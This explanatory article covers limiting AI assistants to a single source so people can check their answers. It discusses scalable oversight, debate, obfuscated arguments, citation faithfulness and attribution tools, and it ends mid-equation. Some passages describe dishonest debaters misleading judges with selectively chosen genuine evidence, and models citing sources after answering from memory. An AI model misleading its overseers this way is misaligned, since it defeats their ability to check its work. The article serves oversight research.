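# Limiting an AI Assistant to a Single Source So That People Can Check Its Answers

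## What does it mean to limit an assistant to one source, and why do it?

An AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, will answer almost any question, and its answers need not be based on anything a reader could look up. A designer can restrict the assistant to answering from one named source, such as a staff handbook, a contract, or one government's published guidance, so that readers can check each answer against that source. This design is a *single-source restriction*, and it produces *source-bound answers*. Assistants that search the web usually produce a *multi-source synthesis* instead, an answer that combines material from many sources into one account.

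The case for limiting an assistant this narrowly comes from a problem that AI safety researchers call *scalable oversight*, which is how to get reliable human judgement of AI work that people cannot easily do or fully check themselves. The person who decides whether to accept an AI answer is the *overseer*, who may be a user about to act on the answer, a reviewer who must approve it, or a rater whose scores developers use to train the model. A rater's mistakes have the widest effect, because a wrong score trains the model to produce more bad answers.

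*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two ways researchers have framed the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues stressed that people have limited time to give to training AI models. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) stressed skill, asking how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of what a task requires. Both concerns apply to ordinary questions. A worker who asks about leave may lack both the legal knowledge to judge the answer and the time to acquire it.

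Checking answers gets harder as models improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person trying to judge the quality of a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that as AI agents doing safety research become more capable, they produce more complex work, and that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind describes a point at which models' ability to generate answers overtakes people's ability to judge them. Bridgers's team chose fact-checking as its test case, partly because people already find it hard.

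Most proposed remedies use AI to help the overseer. Shah and colleagues would reduce a question that is too hard to supervise, step by step, to questions that people can supervise. They also suggest having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. Restricting an assistant to a single source is a more modest remedy and is already common in products. It gives the overseer a text written by experts, so it can do little for a question whose answer nobody has yet written down. Bowman and colleagues deliberately rule out such texts in the experiments they propose, where non-experts must get reliable work out of a more capable model without any help from experts.

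Software splits the source into short sections, selects those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those sections. This step is called *retrieval*. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the whole arrangement in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They contrasted the knowledge a model absorbs in training, which is hard to inspect or revise, with retrieved text, which people can read and replace.

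### Three meanings of "one source"

The phrase "one source" covers three different designs, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

The simplest design uses one document as the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that could answer from a single document chosen by the user and support the answer with a word-for-word quotation. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, is a similar product with more than 30 million users, according to Google's *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, but a notebook can hold many documents. With only one document, a patient overseer could read all of it and find anything the answer left out.

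An assistant restricted to one publisher can use everything that publisher has issued. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws on about 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). One institution is responsible for every page, but nobody will read 80,000 pages to find out whether another page qualifies the one an answer relies on. The assistant also has to choose among the pages and may combine several, so even an answer restricted to one publisher can be a small synthesis.

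A looser design allows many sources in an answer but only one for each claim. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told their models to end every sentence with exactly one citation and discarded any answer that broke the rule. With this design, the overseer compares each sentence with one passage. The rule restricts only the citations. The assistant and its search software still choose the sources, and no publisher vouches for the collection.

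### One question about carer's leave, answered three ways

In a hypothetical case, an employee whose father is ill asks an assistant how much carer's leave she may take in a year. Her employer's handbook allows five unpaid days, but a newer law grants ten and overrides the handbook.

Suppose the assistant answers from what its model learned in training and tells her that employees can usually take about a week. She has nothing to check this against, because the answer cites no page or date, and she can't tell which country or year it applies to. She could ask again in other words and see whether the answer changes, and Bowman and colleagues list that kind of questioning among the tactics open to non-experts. But if the model's training text predates the new law, it may well give the old figure every time.

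An assistant limited to the handbook tells her that she may take up to five unpaid days a year and links to section 7.4. She opens the section, finds the sentence, and confirms within half a minute that the assistant reported the handbook correctly. But section 7.4 contains nothing about the new law, so she is about to give up five days of leave.

An assistant free to search widely retrieves the handbook, the text of the law, a government summary, a trade union's factsheet and a consultant's blog post written before the law changed. It answers that the handbook is out of date, that the law now grants ten days, and that the leave is unpaid unless her contract is more generous. This answer is right, but it is the hardest of the three to check. She would have to find out whether the law is in force, whether it covers part-time staff like her, whether the assistant took any detail from the outdated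 blog post, and whether a page the search missed contains an exemption. An employment lawyer could do this fairly quickly, but she will probably glance at the links and judge the answer by its tone.

The easiest answer to check is the one that misleads her, but the opposite could easily have happened. If the law had not changed, and the synthesis had taken the number ten from another country's rules, the handbook answer would have been both checkable and right. She would have had no easy way to see that the longer answer was wrong, and the two cases look much the same to her.

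The choice of source matters at least as much as the restriction. If the assistant had been limited to the text of the law, its answer would have been ten days, and she could have checked it against a single clause. But someone has to choose the source before she asks, and that person needs some of the knowledge she lacks.

Limiting an assistant to one source is meant to let people who could not judge a broad synthesis still judge its answers. Menick and colleagues write that ordinary users of a language model must either accept its claims blindly or verify them alone, and they argue that a short quotation makes verifying faster. The government's public notice *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) likewise says that links to the pages used make it "simple to double-check" an answer. If this is right, far more people can do much of the oversight, because checking an answer against a handbook requires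 reading it rather than being an expert in employment law.

She wanted to know what she is entitled to, but she can check only whether the answer matches the handbook. She may take a match as proof of the entitlement and end up more confident in a wrong number than the vague answer from memory would have left her. A restricted assistant inherits the gaps and mistakes of its source. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) acknowledges that the assistant can only be as good as the content that departments publish. The assistant can also misread its source.

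Shah and colleagues use the term "safer design patterns" for choices that make a system easier to keep safe but sacrifice something else people want from it. One of their examples is limiting how freely a model explores during training, which makes it less likely to learn to cheat but also less likely to find creative solutions. Limiting an assistant to one source also fits this description, so their advice to measure such trade-offs applies to it.

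### Four questions about any answer

An evaluation has to measure four things separately, because an answer can do well on one and fail another. The carer's leave case raises all four: whether the source supports the answer, whether the answer came from the source, whether the source is right, and whether anything material is missing.

A passage *supports* a claim if a reader would agree that "according to this passage, the claim holds". This test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), whose formal version covers a set of passages and requires that a generic hearer would agree with a chosen level of confidence. The wording need not match. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. It supports the claim that he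 was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the dates. By this test the handbook supports the answer of five days, and the new law makes no difference, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

Menick and colleagues used a different test. They told raters that the evidence must convince them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they knew was false did not count as supported. Under that instruction, a rater who has not heard of the new law would accept the five-day answer, while one who has would reject it. The "according to" test is better for counting supported answers because its result depends less on what the rater knows.

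A passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use it to produce that answer. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach whichever passage seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish the correctness of a citation, meaning that the passage supports the statement, from its *faithfulness*, meaning that the model relied on the passage. Khan and Bhuyan illustrate the difference with a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. Across their tests of a small open model, citations moved to the altered passage for about 14% of claims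 on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web.

This is only indirect evidence about single-source assistants, because the model had five passages to choose from and the test shows how easily its citations shift from one to another. A model limited to one document can still answer from memory instead. On one benchmark, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, the early system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of those questions correctly.

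An overseer who checks every claim may not care where the claims came from, as long as the source supports them, but few overseers check them all. The employee confirms the five days and then trusts the next answer, about how much notice she must give. If the assistant said five because most handbooks in its training text said five, it matched her employer's handbook by luck, and the notice period it gives may come from some other employer's handbook.

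People can seldom tell from the source alone whether it is right. A common safeguard is *abstention*, in which the assistant declines to answer when the source does not settle the matter. This would not have helped the employee, because the handbook gives a clear answer that is wrong. Testing can also miss errors in the source. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists separate criteria for following the retrieved text, for factual accuracy and for completeness, but the accuracy check compares the answer with GOV.UK's own pages.

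A *material omission* is a missing fact that would change what the reader concludes or does. The new law is one, and the handbook doesn't contain it. Other omitted facts are in the source. Suppose that section 7.5 limits carer's leave to staff with a year's service and the answer leaves this out. The handbook supports the answer and is correct on this point, yet an employee who joined in the spring will book leave that she cannot take. She could have found the condition by reading one section further, but the link takes her to section 7.4, where she finds the sentence she was looking for and has little reason to read on.

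## Why should answers that can be checked piece by piece be easier to oversee?

When the employee opened section 7.4 of her handbook and found the sentence about five days, she made a *local check*: she compared one claim with one short passage and did not try to judge the answer as a whole. The case for a single-source restriction depends on such checks adding up to a sound verdict on the whole answer. It has four premises:

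1. The overseer has far less time than redoing the assistant's work would take.
2. The answer splits into claims, each with a short passage behind it.
3. The overseer can carry out each local check reliably.
4. If every claim passes its check, the answer is good.

If all four premises hold, a person who could not have written the answer can still correctly accept or reject it. The last premise is the weakest, because an answer can omit a crucial fact even if every claim in it is supported.

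### Where the idea comes from

AI safety researchers first worked out this reasoning for tasks much harder than reading a handbook. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier subquestions, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better helper, so the person can answer slightly harder questions in the next round. In one of their examples, a person must choose between two designs for a public transport system. The better one isn't obvious, and waiting for the results would take a decade, but the person can weigh separate answers about building costs, likely breakdowns and the districts each design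 would serve.

Christiano and colleagues also considered questions about a hundred-page design document, which is close to the single-source case. The person never reads the whole document, but keeps splitting the question until each piece depends on an isolated fact that someone can look up. Their experiments used five much simpler toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program split the problems in place of a person. The models learned these tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these results give no evidence that people can split up real tasks.

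In the same year, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The debaters pursue a single line of disagreement until they reach a step small enough for the judge to check. For example, suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below about a billion, far too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many fall in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob points to that half. They repeat this with that half, and after about 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add up a few counts and test whether one number is prime.

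Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Irving and colleagues put it. They treat this as an empirical question, and later researchers tested it with debaters who quoted from stories the judges had not read.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to long texts. Their model, a version of GPT-3, summarised short sections of a novel, then summarised the summaries until one covered the whole book. Human labellers wrote and compared summaries for one step at a time, so they could supervise the training without reading the books. Each piece of training data would have been more than 50 times as expensive if they had read each book first. Anyone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text. This is the closest of these early projects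 to a source-bound answer because each final summary drew on a single book, but Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a summary of many sources.

### Does the answer come apart?

Overseers are short of time, so checking an answer must take less time than the work it replaces. Whether it does depends on the source. Ten checks at half a minute each take five minutes, which is much faster than reading a 200-page handbook but probably no faster than reading a two-page contract.

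An answer is easy to split into checkable claims when each claim matches a passage, as "up to five unpaid days" matches the wording of section 7.4. Other claims, such as "The handbook sets no other conditions on carer's leave", are about the entire handbook, so nobody can confirm them by opening one section.

Sometimes a passage seems to support a claim but means something different in context. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only a short section and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller with the same section would have had little reason to object. Similarly, if page 2 of a handbook defines "employee" to exclude agency staff, an agency worker who reads only section 7.4 will misunderstand it.

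Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds through small details across many chapters, with each detail too minor for a chapter summary. The whole book supports the claim that two characters have come to resent each other, but perhaps no single page does. They leave open which kinds of task people can split up without losing evidence this spread out.

### Are the checks reliable?

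Finding the number five in a sentence is very easy, but a small check can still be hard. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that ends with a single disputed inference, which still contains terms the judge has never seen.

People also tend to find what they expect. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge a GPT-4 model's answers to two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each participant received 48 questions over several weeks and could research the model's claims online. Half the participants also received research questions that the model had written to help them test its answers, but these brought no overall benefit. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

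The participants searched the open web and had no cited passage to compare with a claim, so this study doesn't show how often people misread a passage. It does suggest that starting from the answer puts people at a disadvantage, and anyone who follows a citation starts from the answer, as the employee did when looking for a five in section 7.4.

Experiments from 2020 come closer to testing local checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises this work, in which William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

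### What many small checks add up to

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, one of which is false, and an overseer who checks a false claim notices the error 90% of the time. If the overseer checks all ten claims, they catch the false one 90% of the time. If they check only three at random, they catch it 27% of the time, because the false claim is among the three in 30% of cases and they notice it in 90% of those.

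Overseers also sometimes reject true claims. If they do this 5% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with ten true claims passes all ten checks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Claims checked, out of ten | Chance of catching the one false claim | Chance that a fully true answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |

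Spot checks therefore do little for someone who needs to rely on one particular answer. If half of all answers contain one false claim and the other half none, about 42% of the answers that pass three random checks still contain a false claim, not much below the 50% before any checks. Among answers that pass checks of all ten claims, the share is about 10%. Spot checks are more useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether an assistant makes mistakes at all. A reviewer who checks three claims in each of ten faulty answers has about a 96% chance of catching at least one false claim.

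An overseer can recheck a failed claim before rejecting the answer. If a claim has to fail twice, a fully true answer passes all ten checks about 98% of the time, but the chance of catching the false claim falls from 90% to 81%. Both figures assume that the second check is independent of the first, which is doubtful when the same person rereads the same sentence.

Zhang and colleagues turn this trade-off into a set of conditions. They start from the *interactive proof*, an idea from theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues replace the algorithm with a person and use two bounds. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person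 performs a check correctly, so the chance of a mistake is at most 1 − *c*.

A false claim is certain to fail a check only when the person does the check properly and it exposes the error. If *c* is the chance that the person does the check properly and *q* is the chance that a proper check misses the error, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). When *c* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5, this is 0.55, and requiring six passes in a row brings the chance of accepting a false claim below 3%. But a true claim also has to pass all six checks. Even if the model supplies everything the person asks for, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing them.

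These bounds must hold however cleverly the model answers, and Zhang and colleagues show how that can work using a conference timetable that an AI system claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the timetable must meet, such as that no speaker appears in two rooms at once, then picks requirements at random and checks the entries against fixed records. If the timetable breaks only one of 100 requirements, each random check has a 1% chance of picking it. With *c* at 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of wrongly accepting the timetable to 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict about 1% of the time, provided the two readings were independent.

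Several small checks can let through fewer wrong answers than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways a person could check a product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers: redoing the multiplication, or running five quick random tests that each catch a wrong product at least half the time. With the same total effort, and with error rates they assumed, redoing the multiplication could let through a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the five tests. The five tests could reject more correct products, up to 8.9% compared with 6.2%. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of redoing the multiplication, that method also met both of their error targets. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out checks like these, so the comparison shows that splitting a check can help, but not how often it does.

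In trials without people, the same researchers had one AI model question another and decide whether to accept its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check difficult claims. A cited passage can supply some of that knowledge, which favours source-bound answers.

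An overseer can make these checks without knowing how the model reached its answer. This helps because models' visible reasoning, the text they write while working on a task, is becoming less reliable for oversight, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### When passing every check is enough

In formal mathematics, an argument that passes every check is correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 modules of the proof through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference, with no rejections. People could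 therefore know that the theorem was true without following every line themselves.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria for accepting the proof: the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof checkers accept it. Software can check most of this, but experts in Lean and number theory still had to judge whether the statement was correct. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the proof's author could not quietly replace it with an easier one.

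Piece-by-piece checking works for Lean proofs because Lean's rules determine what a proof of the statement must contain, and the kernel rejects any proof that is missing a necessary step. A valid proof also stays valid whatever else anyone learns.

The carer's leave answer has neither protection. It could omit Section 7.5, which limits the leave to staff with a year's service, and still pass every check. The new law overturns the conclusion even though the handbook supports every word of it. Zhang and colleagues similarly note of their own method that checking a source does not show that the source is right.

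### Who decides what gets checked

The conference organiser listed all the requirements from the timetable before questioning the AI system, so its replies couldn't change what was checked. With a source-bound answer, the assistant chooses the claims that the overseer checks, and a material omission isn't among them. Even an overseer who never misjudges a claim will accept an answer that leaves out the year's service. The overseer will find the missing condition only if it happens to be in a passage that the answer cites for something else.

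Wu and colleagues found that labellers rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than any of the individual steps used to produce them. During training, labellers judged each partial summary only against the text the model had received for that step. For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of the whole book on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but the summaries often left out important details, and errors from each level carried over into the next. The lower ratings reflect both problems, so they don't measure omission alone. They do show that the parts can get good marks while the whole is disappointing, even when there is only one source and the model has processed all of it.

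Selective evidence can mislead even when every piece is genuine. Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one dishonest, argued about which digit a picture showed and took turns revealing single pixels to a third program that acted as judge. They could not fake pixels, but they could choose which ones to reveal. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six chosen by the debaters, it sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. Debate helped a great deal, but the dishonest program still won the other 11% of cases using only real pixels. A program judging pixels is very different from a person reading a handbook, but a model that can use only word-for-word quotations is in much the same position as the dishonest program, because it cannot fake a quotation but can choose which ones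 to show.

The honest debater helps because it can show the judge what its opponent left out. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A person making local checks has no opposing debater to point out such omissions.

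Adding an AI critic to a restricted assistant would help only if the critic could look beyond the source. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI systems arguing about a piece of software. One cites a component's official documentation as evidence that the code works. The other replies that the version in use differs from the documentation, and the human judge can quickly check which is right. A critic limited to the documentation could not have made that reply. In the carer's leave case, a critic limited to the handbook could point out section 7.5 but not the new law.

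### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness of debate in 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer without either side knowing where the mistake was. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater can say only that some step must be wrong. That doesn't persuade the judge, because an honest argument can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about it.

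One of their illustrations uses a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no smaller factors and splits this into two claims, that no prime factor lies below some chosen value and that none lies above it. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which to challenge without knowing where the factors lie. Checking a step at random doesn't help much either, because if one step in a hundred is wrong, a judge who checks only one will miss the error 99 times out of 100.

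Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer the best recent reply. In their version of debate, one AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that even it can't find it, it has no reliable way to show which estimate is wrong, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has.

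The method also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If an argument has ten independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If the estimator puts each step at 93%, the conclusion drops to 48%, and a judge can hardly tell whether the argument is wrong or just sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject such arguments because true and false ones look alike. Stability is also hard to define. The definition in an earlier version of their paper led to an error in the main theorem, which three of them later found and corrected.

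A source-bound answer has fewer steps where this kind of flaw could go unnoticed, since most of its claims are only one step away from a passage. A synthesis that compares five sources and draws a conclusion from them has many more. But the source-bound answer still depends on an unstated claim that nothing else in the source or outside it would change the conclusion. An overseer could ask the assistant to state that claim and could then question it like any other, though it would be the hardest claim in the answer to check because no short passage supports it.

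## How is an assistant kept to its source, and does it stay there?

A language model can't set aside its training for the length of one question. When it answers from a staff handbook, everything else it has absorbed about employment law can still shape what it writes. Developers therefore build the restriction around the model, in steps. For the question about carer's leave, the steps would go roughly like this:

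1. **Choose the source.** Someone at the company gives the assistant the current handbook.
2. **Supply the text.** Search software picks the sections closest to the question or, if the handbook is short enough, passes on the whole of it.
3. **Instruct the model.** The software adds an instruction to use nothing but the supplied text.
4. **Write claims with pointers.** The model writes "up to five unpaid days" and attaches a quotation or a section number.
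5. **Match the quotation.** An ordinary program looks for the quoted words in the handbook and rejects the answer if they aren't there.
6. **Check support.** A person or another model judges whether the quoted words support the claim.
7. **Abstain if support is lacking.** The assistant replies that the handbook does not settle the question.

Matching the quotation to the source is the only one of these steps that ordinary software can do perfectly. Judging whether the quotation supports the answer takes a person or a model, and either can get it wrong. An early mistake also limits the later steps. If the search software misses section 7.5, the model never receives the condition about a year's service, and checking the quotation later won't recover it.

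### Telling the model to stay

The simplest method is to instruct the model to use only the source. Besides requiring one citation at the end of each sentence, Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer "using ONLY the numbered passages" and to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer. Their main model, a version of Qwen with seven billion parameters, partly followed these instructions. It declined to answer between 17% and 37% of the questions, depending on the set, but between 9% and 30% of the answers it did give broke the citation rule. If a model often breaks a rule that anyone can check, there is little reason to trust that it used only the passages, which nobody can see. Larger models probably follow such instructions more closely, but the instruction alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

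Instructions may do even less when the model has not been given a source text. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's answer was word-for-word Wikipedia text by calculating the share of the answer's 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. A chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 34.9%, and 36.2% when they told it to use only information attributable to Wikipedia.

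They then trained the habit directly, with a method they call Quote-Tuning. The model wrote several answers to each question in a large set. Software ranked the answers by how much they quoted and paired answers of similar length, and training pushed the model towards the answer in each pair that quoted more. The score rose to 54.5%. Asked who has won the most "most valuable player" awards in American professional basketball, the original model named LeBron James, who has four. The retrained model answered, largely in Wikipedia's own words, with Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who has six.

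Quote-Tuning makes quotation more frequent but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular answer. Twenty-five characters is only four or five words, so a sentence can consist of genuine fragments and still be false. The method also doesn't direct readers to a source page. It draws on what a model has memorized from Wikipedia, so it is only loosely related to an assistant with a handbook, where software can compare each quotation with the document.

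### Exact quotations

GopherCite, a 2022 model, was an early attempt to automate that comparison. Menick and colleagues trained it to write a claim, the title of a document and a quotation, in that order, with markers around each part. As the model wrote the quotation, software blocked any continuation that didn't match the document's text, so readers could be sure that the quoted words appeared in the document.

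A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim, as some of the comparisons in the same paper show. The researchers paired correct answers to factual questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and raters judged only 3.5% of the pairs plausible and supported. With the article's first sentence instead, the figure was 19.1%. GopherCite sometimes also quoted text that didn't support its answer. Asked about the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave the date as 17 March 1977 and accurately quoted several lines of the poem, none of which contained a date.

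Menick and colleagues collected about 33,000 comparisons to steer the model towards quotations that support a claim. In each comparison, a person chose between two answers, each with its quotation. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer people will prefer. GopherCite then wrote up to 64 candidate answers to a question, each from a single web page, and the reward model picked one. On 115 factual questions, raters found 80% of the chosen answers plausible and supported, compared with 50% when GopherCite gave its first answer. They gave the same rating to 83.5% of the answers and evidence that people had selected. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the best version of GopherCite reached 67% on this measure.

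GopherCite also used the reward model to abstain, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate scored below a threshold. Declining about 30% of the questions raised the share of good answers among the rest to more than 90% for the factual questions and more than 80% for the explanations. A designer can set the threshold higher for, say, medical advice than for film trivia.

But the score predicts the judgement of people who have seen only a quotation, and the reward model was given no more of the page than they were. So a quotation from section 7.4 would score just as well whether or not section 7.5 contained an exception. GopherCite could also offer only one quotation per answer, and an answer that gave both the five days and the year's service would have needed two.

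Menick and colleagues acknowledge that a supported answer can be false. On a set of questions that invite false answers, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A true answer is hard to support with a quotation because few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Handbooks probably have a similar bias. They set out what staff may do and seldom list everything they may not, so an assistant that has to quote something may choose a rule that does not quite apply.

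### Pointers that software fills in

In some newer systems, the model writes a pointer to a place in the document instead of writing the quotation itself, and software copies the words from there. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting", and notes that developers must still find and supply the right documents.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers such a system, called *Citations*. According to its documentation, the software first splits each document into sentences. Claude attaches pointers to the claims in its answer, and the software returns the cited sentences with their locations, given as page numbers for a PDF or character positions for plain text. The employee could see the sentence from section 7.4 beside the claim about five days, and a program could take her straight to its place in the document.

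An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". This rules out invented documents and made-up quotations, but it does not guarantee that every claim has a citation. In the current documentation, Anthropic tells developers who extract particular facts from a document to check that each one has a citation, because the system may return none. Claude also reads the document's title and any background notes the developer adds, but it cannot cite them, so part of an answer may rest on text that readers cannot trace through a citation.

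A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. Anthropic (2025) reported that in its own tests the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most of developers' own setups. One customer, Endex, which makes AI tools for financial firms, said that invented sources and formatting errors had fallen from 10% to zero. Without a starting figure, Anthropic's result does not show how often the cited sentences support the claims, and Endex's figure combines two very different kinds of error.

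When the source is a table, software can supply part of the answer as well as the citation. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called SymGen that does this. For example, a model describing a basketball game writes the name of the table entry for the visiting team's city, and software replaces it with the value, "Portland". The model can't miscopy a number inserted this way, and a reader who hovers over the number sees which entry it came from. In a trial with people, SymGen cut checking time by about 20%.

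Three of the researchers checked every reference in 20 game summaries and found more than 99% correct. When the researchers instead added references by searching the finished text for values from the table, only 35% to 46% were correct. Several entries may contain the same number, so a search for "30" could match either a player's points or a team's.

If the handbook had a table of leave entitlements, an assistant could fill in "five" from the entry for carer's leave. But the model would still choose the surrounding words, which need no reference. It could write "five days of paid leave" with a correct reference for the number but no support for the word "paid".

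### Did the model use the passage?

The values that SymGen fills in come from the source. With the other methods, a reader can open the cited passage but can't tell whether the model got its answer there. GopherCite's format puts the claim first, so the model chose its quotation after writing its answer. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

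Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user asking for the capital of Germany, which almost any model can give from memory. The search software supplies two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from that document. The model may instead have answered from memory and cited the document because it matched, and the reader would see the same thing on the screen. The model might also answer from memory and cite the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, which makes the citation incorrect as well as unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call answering from memory and then finding a document to cite *post-rationalisation*.

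They define a faithful citation as one where the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Comparing the answer with the document can't reveal a causal effect, so researchers test for one by changing the documents and seeing whether the answer changes.

One way to check whether an assistant relied on its source is to remove text from the source. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that reads an article about cacti and answers that their spines are a defence against herbivores. If the assistant relied on the article's sentence about protection from herbivores, deleting that sentence should make that answer much less likely.

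Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a measurement. The model first answers with the full text. Software then deletes a random selection of sentences and records how probable the original answer is, given what remains. After a few dozen rounds with different selections, the software fits an equation that predicts the probability from the sentences that were present:

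log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

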